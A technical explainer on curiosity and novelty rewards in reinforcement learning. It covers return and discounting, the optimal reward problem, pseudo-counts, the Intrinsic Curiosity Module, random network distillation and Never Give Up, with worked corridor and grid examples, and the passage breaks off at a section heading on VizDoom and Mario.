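# Curiosity and Novelty Rewards: Competent Behavior Without a Task Reward

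## Task reward, intrinsic reward and two ways to judge a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives after each action. In most applications this number tracks progress on a task, such as points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot has walked. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built programs that earn reward for meeting situations that are new to them or that they fail to predict. Some of these programs have learned to play games, walk and navigate, although they get no reward specifically for winning, walking or reaching a destination.

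Whether such a reward is good depends on what its designers expect of it. They may expect it to express what they want, or only that training on it will produce the behavior they want. Rewards for novelty and surprise can meet the second expectation while falling far short of the first.

### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a *state*, the information it has about its situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. In a video game, the state might be the last few screens, and the actions might be button presses on the controller. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as single games, and the agent starts over after each one.

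A good action may pay off only much later, so the agent has to weigh whole sequences of rewards. The quantity that it tries to make large is the *return*, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. Since both the environment and the policy may be random, the best policy is the one with the highest average return.

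At the start, the agent does not know which actions earn reward, and the simplest remedy is to let it try actions at random. This works when almost every action earns some reward. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) explains that when reward comes only after a long sequence of specific actions, random behavior almost never produces that sequence, so the agent gets no reward to learn from. This is the main practical reason for giving an agent some other reward.

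### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The *task reward*, also called the extrinsic reward, measures how well the agent does the task that the designer cares about. An *intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience, without reference to a task. Belikov (2026) gives a similar definition in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward may be computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, not from hidden facts about the environment. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two students, one who does the mathematics homework out of interest and one who does it for the grade.

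The distinction between task and intrinsic reward is less firm than the definitions suggest. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues concluded that no computational feature separates the two, and that they differ only in how directly the rewarded behavior relates to success. For the systems discussed here, though, a simple test is enough. A reward is intrinsic if the same formula could run unchanged in a different game without anyone specifying what counts as winning.

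A *bonus* is an intrinsic reward for novelty or surprise. A *curiosity reward* is a bonus equal to the error of a model that predicts what the agent will observe next. A *novelty reward* is a bonus that is high for states the agent has rarely visited and falls as the agent visits them more.

Researchers usually add the bonus to the task reward and train the agent to maximize the sum, which *Hyper* (2024) gives as the general form of curiosity-driven exploration. In *pure exploration*, the agent trains on the bonus alone, and the experimenters record the task reward only to measure the result. When an agent trained on the sum scores well, it may have learned mostly from the task reward. When an agent scores well after pure exploration, its competence must come from the bonus, from the way the environment is built, or from a leak in the set-up, such as a signal that the game has ended.

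### Two standards for a reward

Under the *fidelity standard*, a reward is good if, of any two behaviors, the one the designer prefers earns the higher return. Theorists have formalized this in several ways, which differ in the behaviors they compare. The standard is close to the textbook view. Singh and colleagues cite Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's maxim that the reward should specify what a robot is to achieve, but not how. It is also the default in practice. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) point out in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer's purposes amount to a preference over possible behaviors, and that most research gives the agent those purposes without asking whether the agent's goal should be the same.

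Under the *results standard*, a reward is good if the policies trained on it serve the designer well. How the reward ranks behaviors that training never produces is beside the point. The standard goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who took evolution as their model. Animals do not pursue offspring as such. They pursue food, sex, play and exploration, because ancestors with those rewards left more offspring. An engineer can likewise set up a contest among candidate rewards and keep the one whose agent scores highest on the engineer's own measure. Researchers call this contest the *optimal reward problem*, which is also the title of Sorg's 2011 dissertation. In the notation of the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues, the winner is

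$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle} \, \{ F(h) \}$$

The symbols read as follows:

- $A$ is the agent: its learning algorithm, its memory and all its settings, except for the reward.
- $R_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $r_A$ is any one of them.
- $E$ is an environment, and $P(E)$ gives the probability of each environment in which the agent may have to perform.
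- $\langle A(r_A), E \rangle$ stands for agent $A$ living and learning in environment $E$ with reward $r_A$, and $h$ is a history that this process generates, the record of what the agent observed and did over its lifetime.
- $F$ is the designer's own measure, which turns a history into a number. Singh and colleagues call it fitness.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over the histories that may arise in one environment and then over environments.
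- $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest average, and $r_A^*$ is that candidate, the *optimal reward*.

There are two nested searches here, which *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) writes out separately. In the inner search, the agent looks for the policy with the highest intrinsic return. The outer search, which is the only one that uses $F$, adjusts the intrinsic reward so that this policy collects more task reward.

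The subscript $A$ matters because the optimal reward is specific to an agent and a range of environments, so the best reward for one learner may not be the best for another. The set $R_A$ must also contain the direct reward, which gives the agent $F$ as it earns it, so the optimal reward can never do worse than the direct reward. Singh and colleagues use $F$ to score an agent's whole lifetime, including the early part when it performs badly. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) keep the lifetime measure in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* but note that one could score only the final episode, which is closer to how most people judge a trained game player.

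### A corridor with a coin

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of ten cells, with a coin in cell 10. It starts each episode in cell 1 and has 50 steps, each to the left or right; a step against a wall leaves it where it is. The designer scores an episode 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if it does not. The agent's own reward is 1 whenever it enters a cell for the first time in that episode, and 0 otherwise. This is one of the simplest novelty rewards, and its formula does not refer to the coin. The state has to include which cells the agent has already entered, because otherwise the agent could not tell which steps would be rewarded.

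With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the right enters nine new cells in nine steps and earns a return of $1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^8 = 6.13$. An agent that turns back for good at cell 4 earns 2.71. One that wastes its first step and then walks straight earns 5.51, because the delay shrinks every later reward. Any step that does not enter a new cell lowers the return, so the best policy is to walk right without stopping. An agent that learns this policy reaches the coin on the ninth step.

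An agent that moves at random needs 90 steps on average to reach the coin, and it succeeds within 50 steps in only about 36 percent of episodes. In a corridor of a hundred cells, the average rises to 9,900 steps. An agent rewarded only for the coin has nothing to learn from until it reaches the coin by chance, whereas the novelty reward guides it from the first step.

If the designer replaces the coin in cell 10 with a pit and scores a fall as −10, the agent's own reward stays the same. The agent therefore learns the same behavior and walks straight into the pit in every episode.

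| Behavior | Return from the novelty reward | Designer's score with a coin | Designer's score with a pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to cell 10 | 6.13 | 1 | −10 |
| Walks to cell 9 and stays there | 5.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits 20 steps, then walks to cell 10 | 0.74 | 1 | −10 |
| Stays in cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The novelty reward fails the fidelity standard even with the coin in place. The designer prefers an agent that dawdles and gets the coin to one that stops a cell short, but the reward ranks them the other way round. It passes the results standard because training produces neither behavior, but instead the walk in the first row, which is the best by both measures. In the pit corridor, the reward fails both standards badly, and the trained agent does worse than a random agent, which averages about −3.6.

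Adding the bonus to the task reward would fix the second case. The last cell would then give a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, and an agent that had learned this would stop at cell 9. An agent rewarded only for exploring would continue to the last cell. Pure exploration serves the designer's goal only if novelty leads there, and whether real games and mazes are more like the corridor with the coin or the one with the pit is an empirical question.

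### Why a different reward can win

Singh and colleagues tested rewards in small grid worlds, where a computer could try thousands of candidates. One world in their 2009 paper had food in one corner and water in another. The designer's measure counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Many of the 3,240 candidate rewards beat the best direct reward, and all of those penalized thirst, which the designer's measure did not include. Scores were sensitive to the size of the penalty and peaked at a value of 0.04. Rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough.

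The 2010 paper includes an example similar to the corridor one. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird cannot see it until it stands on the same cell. The candidate rewards combined a term for eating with a recency bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, while one that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best mixture, the bird ate 408.7. That mixture gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147.

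The bird did so badly with the direct reward because it planned with a faulty model of its world. The model predicted food wherever the bird had found food before, so the bird got stuck. The bonus kept it moving to places it had not tried lately. But the bird also needed the small reward for eating, so this is not a case of pure exploration. Without that reward, Singh and colleagues note, the bird would have stood on the worm and eaten it only by accident.

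The gain therefore came from making up for a defect in the agent. Sorg and colleagues tested this explanation directly by letting the bird see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. No reward lay more than eight steps away, so a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead behaved optimally on the direct reward, and no other reward improved on it. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever the reward. Between these extremes, the recency bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own.

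These experiments show that a reward that departs from the designer's goal can serve that goal better. They give less support to curiosity itself, because in each experiment the search picked the winning reward by testing candidates against the designer's measure. The penalty for thirst shows how narrow the winning range can be. People designed the commonly used bonuses by hand, without such a search, from intuitions about animals or good exploration. Zheng and colleagues observe that these bonuses often fit the task poorly, so if one still passes the results standard, its success needs an explanation.

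### From puzzle-solving monkeys to deep learning

The idea of intrinsic motivation came from psychology. Clark Hull's theory, dominant in the 1940s, explained all behavior by bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or by things an animal had learned to associate with relieving them. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward, and proposed an intrinsic drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues review other findings that supported intrinsic motivation. Hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar spaces before they ate, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Learned association could not easily explain this behavior, because animals lose interest in a signal that predicts food when the food stops coming, but they stay interested in exploring even without food. Children also explore too soon after birth to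 have learned that exploring brings rewards.

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to machines. In papers from 1991, he proposed defining a reward that imitates curiosity and leaving the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. Belikov credits him with the first formal methods of this kind, though Sutton had used a recency bonus, much like the bird's, a year earlier. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Chentanez, Barto and Singh adopted the psychologists' notion of doing something for its own sake, hoping that agents would build skills they could reuse on later tasks.

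Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, revived both early lines of work. Zheng and colleagues trace rewards for prediction error from Schmidhuber to Pathak and colleagues in 2017. They trace the other line, rewards based on how often the agent has visited a state, from Sutton to Bellemare and colleagues in 2016. Agents now learned from the pixels of a game screen, where the same picture seldom appears twice, so simply counting visits, as in the ten-cell corridor, no longer worked.

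## How curiosity and novelty bonuses are computed

Because game screens seldom repeat exactly, researchers estimate novelty or surprise with models that learn while the agent plays. They base most of the resulting bonuses on visit counts, errors in predicting the next observation, or errors in copying a random neural network's output.

### Counting visits

A count-based bonus depends on $n$, the number of times the agent has visited a state across all episodes so far. The usual formula is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. It shrinks gradually and doesn't reset between episodes, unlike the reward in the corridor, which the agent got only on its first visit to a cell in each episode.

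The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in an average estimated from $n$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it tracks how wrong the agent may still be about a state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) starts from an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008. The algorithm adds such a bonus to the estimated task reward and has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus of $1/n$ would fall from 0.25 on the fourth visit to 0.01 on the hundredth. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks this fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behavior, because the agent explores too little. Both results assume that the agent also receives the task reward and that the environment's states can be listed.

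Counting visits fails when the states are images. Bellemare and colleagues tested agents on games for the Atari 2600, an old console that is a standard test for learning agents. They shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, but even this format allows about $10^{1593}$ different pictures. If an enemy moves by one pixel, the picture is new. Almost every screen therefore has a count of zero when the agent reaches it and earns the full bonus, so the agent gets no larger bonus for entering a new room than for standing still while an enemy walks about.

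### Pseudo-counts

The agent needs a count for each screen that also goes up when it sees a similar one. Bellemare and colleagues obtain this count from a *density model*, a program that learns from the screens seen so far and assigns a probability to any screen. Let $\rho_n(x)$ be the probability of screen $x$ after $n$ screens, and $\rho'_n(x)$ its probability after the model trains on $x$ once more. This extra training barely changes the probability of a familiar screen but raises that of an unfamiliar one by a large factor.

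To turn the jump into a count, they treat the probability as a fraction, with an unknown pseudo-count $\hat{N}_n(x)$ on top and an unknown total $\hat{n}$ below, and require that one more sighting add one to each. Multiplied out, the two conditions are

$$\hat{N}_n(x) = \hat{n}\,\rho_n(x), \qquad \hat{N}_n(x)+1 = (\hat{n}+1)\,\rho'_n(x)$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat{N}_n(x) = \frac{\rho_n(x)\,\bigl(1-\rho'_n(x)\bigr)}{\rho'_n(x)-\rho_n(x)}$$

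Suppose one screen accounted for 2 of the first 100 observations, and the model uses observed frequencies as probabilities. The screen's probability is 0.02 before another sighting and 3/101, or 0.0297, after it. The formula returns 2, the true count. Now suppose a more capable model has been trained on many similar screens but never on this one. It assigns the screen a probability of 0.001, which rises to 0.0012 after one sighting. The pseudo-count is about 5, so the agent receives about the same bonus as for a state it has visited five times.

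Bellemare and colleagues checked the formula on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between 250,000 frames of waiting and 250,000 frames of walking up. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first arrival and then grew roughly in line with the real number of arrivals, although the cars were in different positions each time. By the end, the chicken had been at its start position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, and the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures. For a bonus, accurate totals matter less than the right order among states and a steady decline with repeated visits.

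The bonus was $0.05\,(\hat{N}_n(x)+0.01)^{-1/2}$. The 0.01 keeps it finite when the pseudo-count is zero. A completely new screen gives a bonus of 0.5, while one with a pseudo-count of 100 gives 0.005. Bellemare and colleagues picked the factor 0.05 after trying several values.

The formula makes demands on the density model. Training on a screen must raise that screen's probability, or the pseudo-count turns negative. The model must also see each screen exactly once, in order, and its learning must slow down at the right rate. The simple model of 2016 suited these conditions, but neural networks do not. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, used a slimmed-down PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. A training step sometimes overshot and lowered the probability of the very screen it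 had used, so they counted any such drop as zero. The network also learned best at a constant rate, so they left its training alone and shrank the measured gain instead:

$$\hat{N}_n(x) = \Bigl(\exp\bigl(c\,n^{-1/2}\,\max(\mathrm{PG}_n(x),0)\bigr)-1\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PG}_n(x) = \log\rho'_n(x)-\log\rho_n(x)$$

PG is the *prediction gain*, and $c$ is a constant set to 0.1. They chose the shrinking schedule because agents explored hard games best with it. They therefore used game performance to choose some of the settings, which is an informal way of comparing candidate rewards.

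Pseudo-counts also require a lot of computation. Each step takes two evaluations of the density model and one update, and Ostrovski and colleagues computed the bonus on only a quarter of the steps for one of their agents. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) list this complexity and the strict conditions on the model as the method's main drawbacks.

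### Errors in predicting what comes next

A curiosity reward takes the agent's actions into account. A *forward model* receives the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next observation, usually not as raw pixels but as a list of numbers that describe it, its *features* $\phi(x_{t+1})$. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and what happens:

$$r_t = \bigl\lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert_2^2$$

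The forward model $f$ trains on the same transitions, so its error falls where the agent has been often. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the error is also high where events are complicated, however often the agent has seen them. The reward is therefore high for events that are hard to predict as well as for unfamiliar ones.

Aubret and colleagues explain why squared prediction error mixes the agent's ignorance with the environment's randomness. They start with a more principled quantity, the information that a transition gives about how the environment works. It has one term for the agent's failure to predict and another that corrects for the environment's randomness. Dropping the correction leaves the squared error, but this is safe only if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, a source of endless randomness,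 or *noisy TV*, can keep giving a curious agent rewards forever.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to solve the problem by choosing better features. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict every pixel of the leaves, so the agent would stay curious about them even though they don't affect it. They divide what an agent sees into three groups: things it can control, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it cannot control and that don't affect it (such as the leaves). Good features should describe only the first two groups.

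Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* learns such features from a second prediction task. It has three parts:

- An encoder turns the state, four small grey frames from the game, into 288 features.
- An inverse model receives the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features. Its squared error, times a constant, is the reward.

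To predict the action, the inverse model needs features that show what the action changed, such as the walls shifting to the left. The movement of leaves does not help, so training does not push the encoder to represent it. An encoder trained only for the forward model could also output the same numbers for every screen, which would make prediction perfect and the reward zero everywhere. The inverse task prevents this because the inverse model could not identify the action from identical features.

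All the parts train together, by minimizing

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr] + (1-\beta)\,L_I + \beta\,L_F$$

where $L_I$ is the error of the inverse model, $L_F$ is the error of the forward model, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are weights. The minus sign means that the policy gains from high rewards. The policy thus learns to find transitions that the forward model gets wrong, while the forward model learns to get them right.

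The design does not fully produce the features Pathak and colleagues wanted. The encoder is trained to help guess the agent's last action. Describing what the agent controls helps with that, but describing the other driver's car helps much less. Aubret and colleagues add that the features may miss whatever the agent controls only in the long run, because the inverse model compares two successive states and some consequences appear many steps later.

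### Four ways to describe a screen

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues compared four sets of features on three properties. *Compact* features are few in number and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easy to predict. *Sufficient* features keep everything important, because the agent gets no reward for discovering anything its features leave out. *Stable* features stay the same throughout training. If the features of a given screen change, the forward model must keep relearning them, and its error rises even when the agent experiences nothing new.

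| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |

Raw pixels keep all the information in an image and stay fixed during training, but there are thousands of them, and small irrelevant details can dominate the prediction error. Random features come from a neural network whose weights, its adjustable numbers, are kept at their random starting values. These features may not capture what matters, but they also stay fixed. An *autoencoder* learns to compress an image into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the image, so its features retain most of the content, including noise. Inverse-dynamics features are the ones used in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

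No option in the table has a "yes" in every column. Training the learned features in advance could stabilize them, but that would require a representative collection of screens, and an agent that moves at random can gather screens only from near the start of the game. Burda and colleagues therefore compared the options by experiment. In their games, pixels did badly and random features did surprisingly well.

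### Random network distillation

If a random network can describe screens well enough, one can simplify further and drop the prediction of the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did this with two neural networks. The *target* network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. These numbers have no meaning. The *predictor* network $\hat{f}$ trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to output the same numbers as the target. The bonus for reaching an observation is the remaining error:

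$$i_t = \bigl\lVert \hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

The error falls as screens become familiar because a neural network usually does better on inputs like those it has trained on. In each round, the agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game. The program computes the bonus for every screen, updates the policy to earn more, and trains the predictor on a random quarter of the new screens. RND needs no density model, forward model or inverse model, and computing the bonus takes little extra time.

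Burda and colleagues demonstrated the principle on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant and varying the other digit's share. The zeros stood for states the agent had seen many times, and the other digit stood for rare ones. The more examples of the rarer digit a predictor had trained on, the lower its error was on new images of that digit. Because the test images were new, the lower error did not come from memorizing particular pictures.

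In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- The predictor has trained on too few similar examples. This is *epistemic* or reducible uncertainty, which more data would remove.
- The answer depends on chance. This is *aleatoric* or irreducible uncertainty, which no amount of data removes.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the answer.
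- Training has failed to find the best predictor, although one exists.

A forward model's prediction errors can have four causes: a lack of similar training examples, chance, a model that is missing information or is too simple, and failures of training. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation (RND) rules out chance, because its target always gives the same output for the same screen. It also rules out missing information and excessive simplicity, because the predictor can be at least as complex as the target. Training can still fail. Random events can also still affect RND by producing new screens, which earn a bonus whatever caused them.

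RND computes its bonus from one observation at a time, so it can miss unusual sequences. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, built a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles that ends with several blue tiles in a row. The agent sees only the tile it stands on. By the time it reaches the end, the RND bonus for blue has vanished, so it gets no bonus for the surprising sequence. In their own method, the predictor has to predict a discounted sum of the target's future outputs, and the bonus jumps at the end of the corridor. With a discount factor of zero, the sum has only one term and the method becomes RND.

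### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

If a novelty bonus fades over the agent's lifetime, the agent has no reason to cross a familiar room again, even if there is an unexplored door on the far side. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) therefore combines a lifetime bonus of this kind with a novelty reward that resets every episode.

The episodic part stores the features of every observation in a memory, which it empties when an episode begins. The features come from an inverse model like the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, so a crowd of pedestrians passing by should not count as progress. At each step, the program finds the $k$ stored entries nearest to the current features $f(x_t)$ and computes

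$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K(f(x_t), f_i)} + c}, \qquad K(x,y) = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2(x,y)/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two entries. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance $d$ between them grows. Dividing by $d_m^2$, a running average of squared distances to near neighbors, adapts the scale to the game. The constants $\epsilon$ and $c$ are both 0.001. The sum of similarities acts as a pseudo-count that covers only the current episode, so the bonus again follows the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule.

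With ten neighbors, all at the average distance, each similarity is about 0.001 and the reward is about 9.9. If one of the ten is an exact match because the agent has returned to a place from earlier in the episode, the reward drops to about 1. This drop is immediate, whereas a neural predictor needs many training steps to register a visit.

The lifetime part is a multiplier based on RND:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\bigl\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\bigr\}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 + \frac{\text{err}(x_t) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

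Here $\text{err}(x_t)$ is the RND error, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its running mean and standard deviation. A screen with an average error has a multiplier of 1, and one with an error two standard deviations above average has a multiplier of 3. The multiplier never drops below 1, so familiarity can remove the increase for lifetime novelty but not the episodic reward. The agent still gets a reward the first time it reaches a state in a new episode, even if it has visited that state thousands of times before.

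*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two other bonuses that use the same combination, RIDE and NovelD. Both reward the difference in novelty between successive states and keep a table of visits for each episode. RIDE divides the bonus by the square root of the state's visit count in that episode, and NovelD gives it only on the first visit to a state in an episode, as the corridor reward did.

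The bonus in Never Give Up does not fade, so the agent would never stop exploring to focus on its task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to follow up to 32 policies, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with zero weight pursues only the task reward.

### Rewards that change during training

The value of a bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so it changes during training, whereas a point in a video game keeps the same value throughout. As counts rise and density models and predictors improve, behavior that once earned a high return comes to earn a low one. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues distinguish this intended change from the drift of learned features, which serves no purpose. Using frozen features avoids that drift.

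The fidelity standard concerns how a reward ranks behaviors, and it is harder to apply to a bonus because the bonus's ranking changes during training. Early on, the bonus may favor crossing the first room, and later it may favor some other behavior. The ranking at the end of training also does little to explain the agent's earlier behavior, because the policy developed under a series of different rewards.

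A falling bonus also makes learning harder. An agent typically estimates the return it can expect from each state, and those estimates go out of date as the bonus falls. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also note that the current screen no longer determines the reward, since the same screen may earn a large reward in one episode and a small one in the next. Their agent therefore receives its last intrinsic reward as an input and has a memory of the episode so far.

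In both papers, Burda and colleagues normalize each bonus by dividing it by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary, which keeps the bonuses on a similar scale. Without this step, a setting that works in one game, or early in training, may fail in another game or later on. When the bonus is the only reward, dividing all rewards by the same positive number affects how smoothly the agent learns but doesn't change which policy is best. When the agent also receives a task reward, the division also helps determine how much weight novelty has relative to that reward.

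RND also needs normalized observations. The target network never trains, so it cannot adapt to a game whose screens are unusually dark or uniform. Its outputs might hardly differ from one screen to the next. For each pixel, the program subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation and clips the result to between -5 and 5. Before training begins, an agent that moves at random provides the first estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

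Normalization doesn't control how quickly a bonus fades, but designers can partly control this by choosing how much data the predictor trains on. With more copies of the game running in parallel, the predictor would receive more data per update, and the bonus would fade before the policy could use it. Burda and colleagues kept the rate constant by discarding some of the predictor's data. The predictor trained on all the screens with 32 copies, a quarter of them with 128, and about 3 percent with 1,024.

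### Does RND reward novelty?

The usual explanation of RND is that its error measures novelty, which the agent learns to seek. Recent theory gives some support to the claim that the error measures novelty. A common way to measure a network's uncertainty is to train many networks from different random starts (a *deep ensemble*) and measure how much their predictions differ. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected RND error equals the variance of such an ensemble, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks that have finished training on fixed data, but a playing agent has finite networks and its data keep changing. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also treats the RND error as a measure of reducible uncertainty, but warns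 that seemingly small choices in the random network and its training can substantially affect exploration.

Even with fixed data, the error can be misleading. A predictor could in principle copy the target perfectly everywhere, which would make the bonus zero even for screens the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues took the MNIST result as evidence that ordinary training does not generalize too well. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, found that it can. They trained a predictor on points around a circle, and its error inside the circle, where there were no data, was about as low as on the circle itself.

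Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two networks. The target and predictor usually share an architecture, so the target mostly varies in ways that the predictor extrapolates easily. They replaced the target with a set of cosine waves whose typical wavelength the designer can choose. Short waves are hard to extrapolate, so the prediction error stays high on inputs unlike the training data. The new target separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, and agents trained with it performed better on several benchmarks, including Atari games.

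In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal challenge both parts of the explanation. They trained an agent on the RND bonus alone in an empty square grid of about 2,500 positions. The agent started in one corner, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps. A true measure of novelty can only fall as visits accumulate, but the RND bonus sometimes rose. In one corner, it rose from zero in episode 10 to close to 0.2 in episode 20, when it was the highest in the grid. A larger predictor network did not prevent such increases.

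They then compared the agent with a random policy to see whether the agent collected much of the bonus. The table gives the average return of both, measured by the RND bonus at that point in training.

| Policy | Episode 10 | Episode 15 | Episode 20 | Episode 25 | Episode 30 | Episode 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.01 | 27.34 | 21.50 | 12.03 | 10.64 | 5.95 |
| Trained on RND | 218.77 | 14.71 | 0.62 | 1.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

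The agent was far ahead at episode 10 and far behind from episode 20 on. Mahankali and colleagues repeated the comparison with settings that made the policy more or less random. Across all settings, the random policy won 19 of 24 comparisons.

This shows that the agent did not maximize its reward, but the reward may still have guided it. The predictor trains on the places the agent visits, so the bonus falls first along the agent's route. An agent that followed the bonus well would have used it up there, and would look poor when compared with the bonus remaining elsewhere. A bonus that rises again in neglected places may even be useful, like the recency bonus that led Singh and colleagues' bird to return to corridors it had not tried lately. The results do mean that we cannot predict an agent's behavior by working out which policy would earn the most bonus, because training never reaches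 that policy.

The last experiment by Mahankali and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the usual explanation. They replaced RND with a bonus unrelated to novelty, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a random network, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. They re-randomized the last layer of $\Phi$ from time to time. They tested this bonus on 13 Atari games in which RND clearly improves on using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no bonus. The random bonus achieved 73 percent of RND's improvement overall and did better than RND in seven of the games. Without the re-randomization, it achieved only 37 percent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game whose rewards are very far apart, the random bonus achieved only 22 percent, so it seems to matter there that RND's bonus fades with experience.

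In all 13 games the agents also received the task reward, so the result is limited evidence about pure exploration. A random bonus of this form cannot direct an agent for long. If $\Phi$ stays fixed and the agent's life never ends, each later term cancels part of the one before, and the discounted sum comes to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for starting state $s_0$. Every policy then earns the same total bonus. The bonus can still disturb learning, and when there is a task reward, that may be enough to stop the agent from repeating unproductive behavior. The only test without a task reward was in the small grid, where agents trained on either bonus reached similar positions. That grid is so small that a million training steps average about 400 visits per position.

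## Agents trained on curiosity alone across many games

The first large tests of pure exploration took place in video games. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained agents in two games with the prediction error of their Intrinsic Curiosity Module as the only reward.

### VizDoom and Mario

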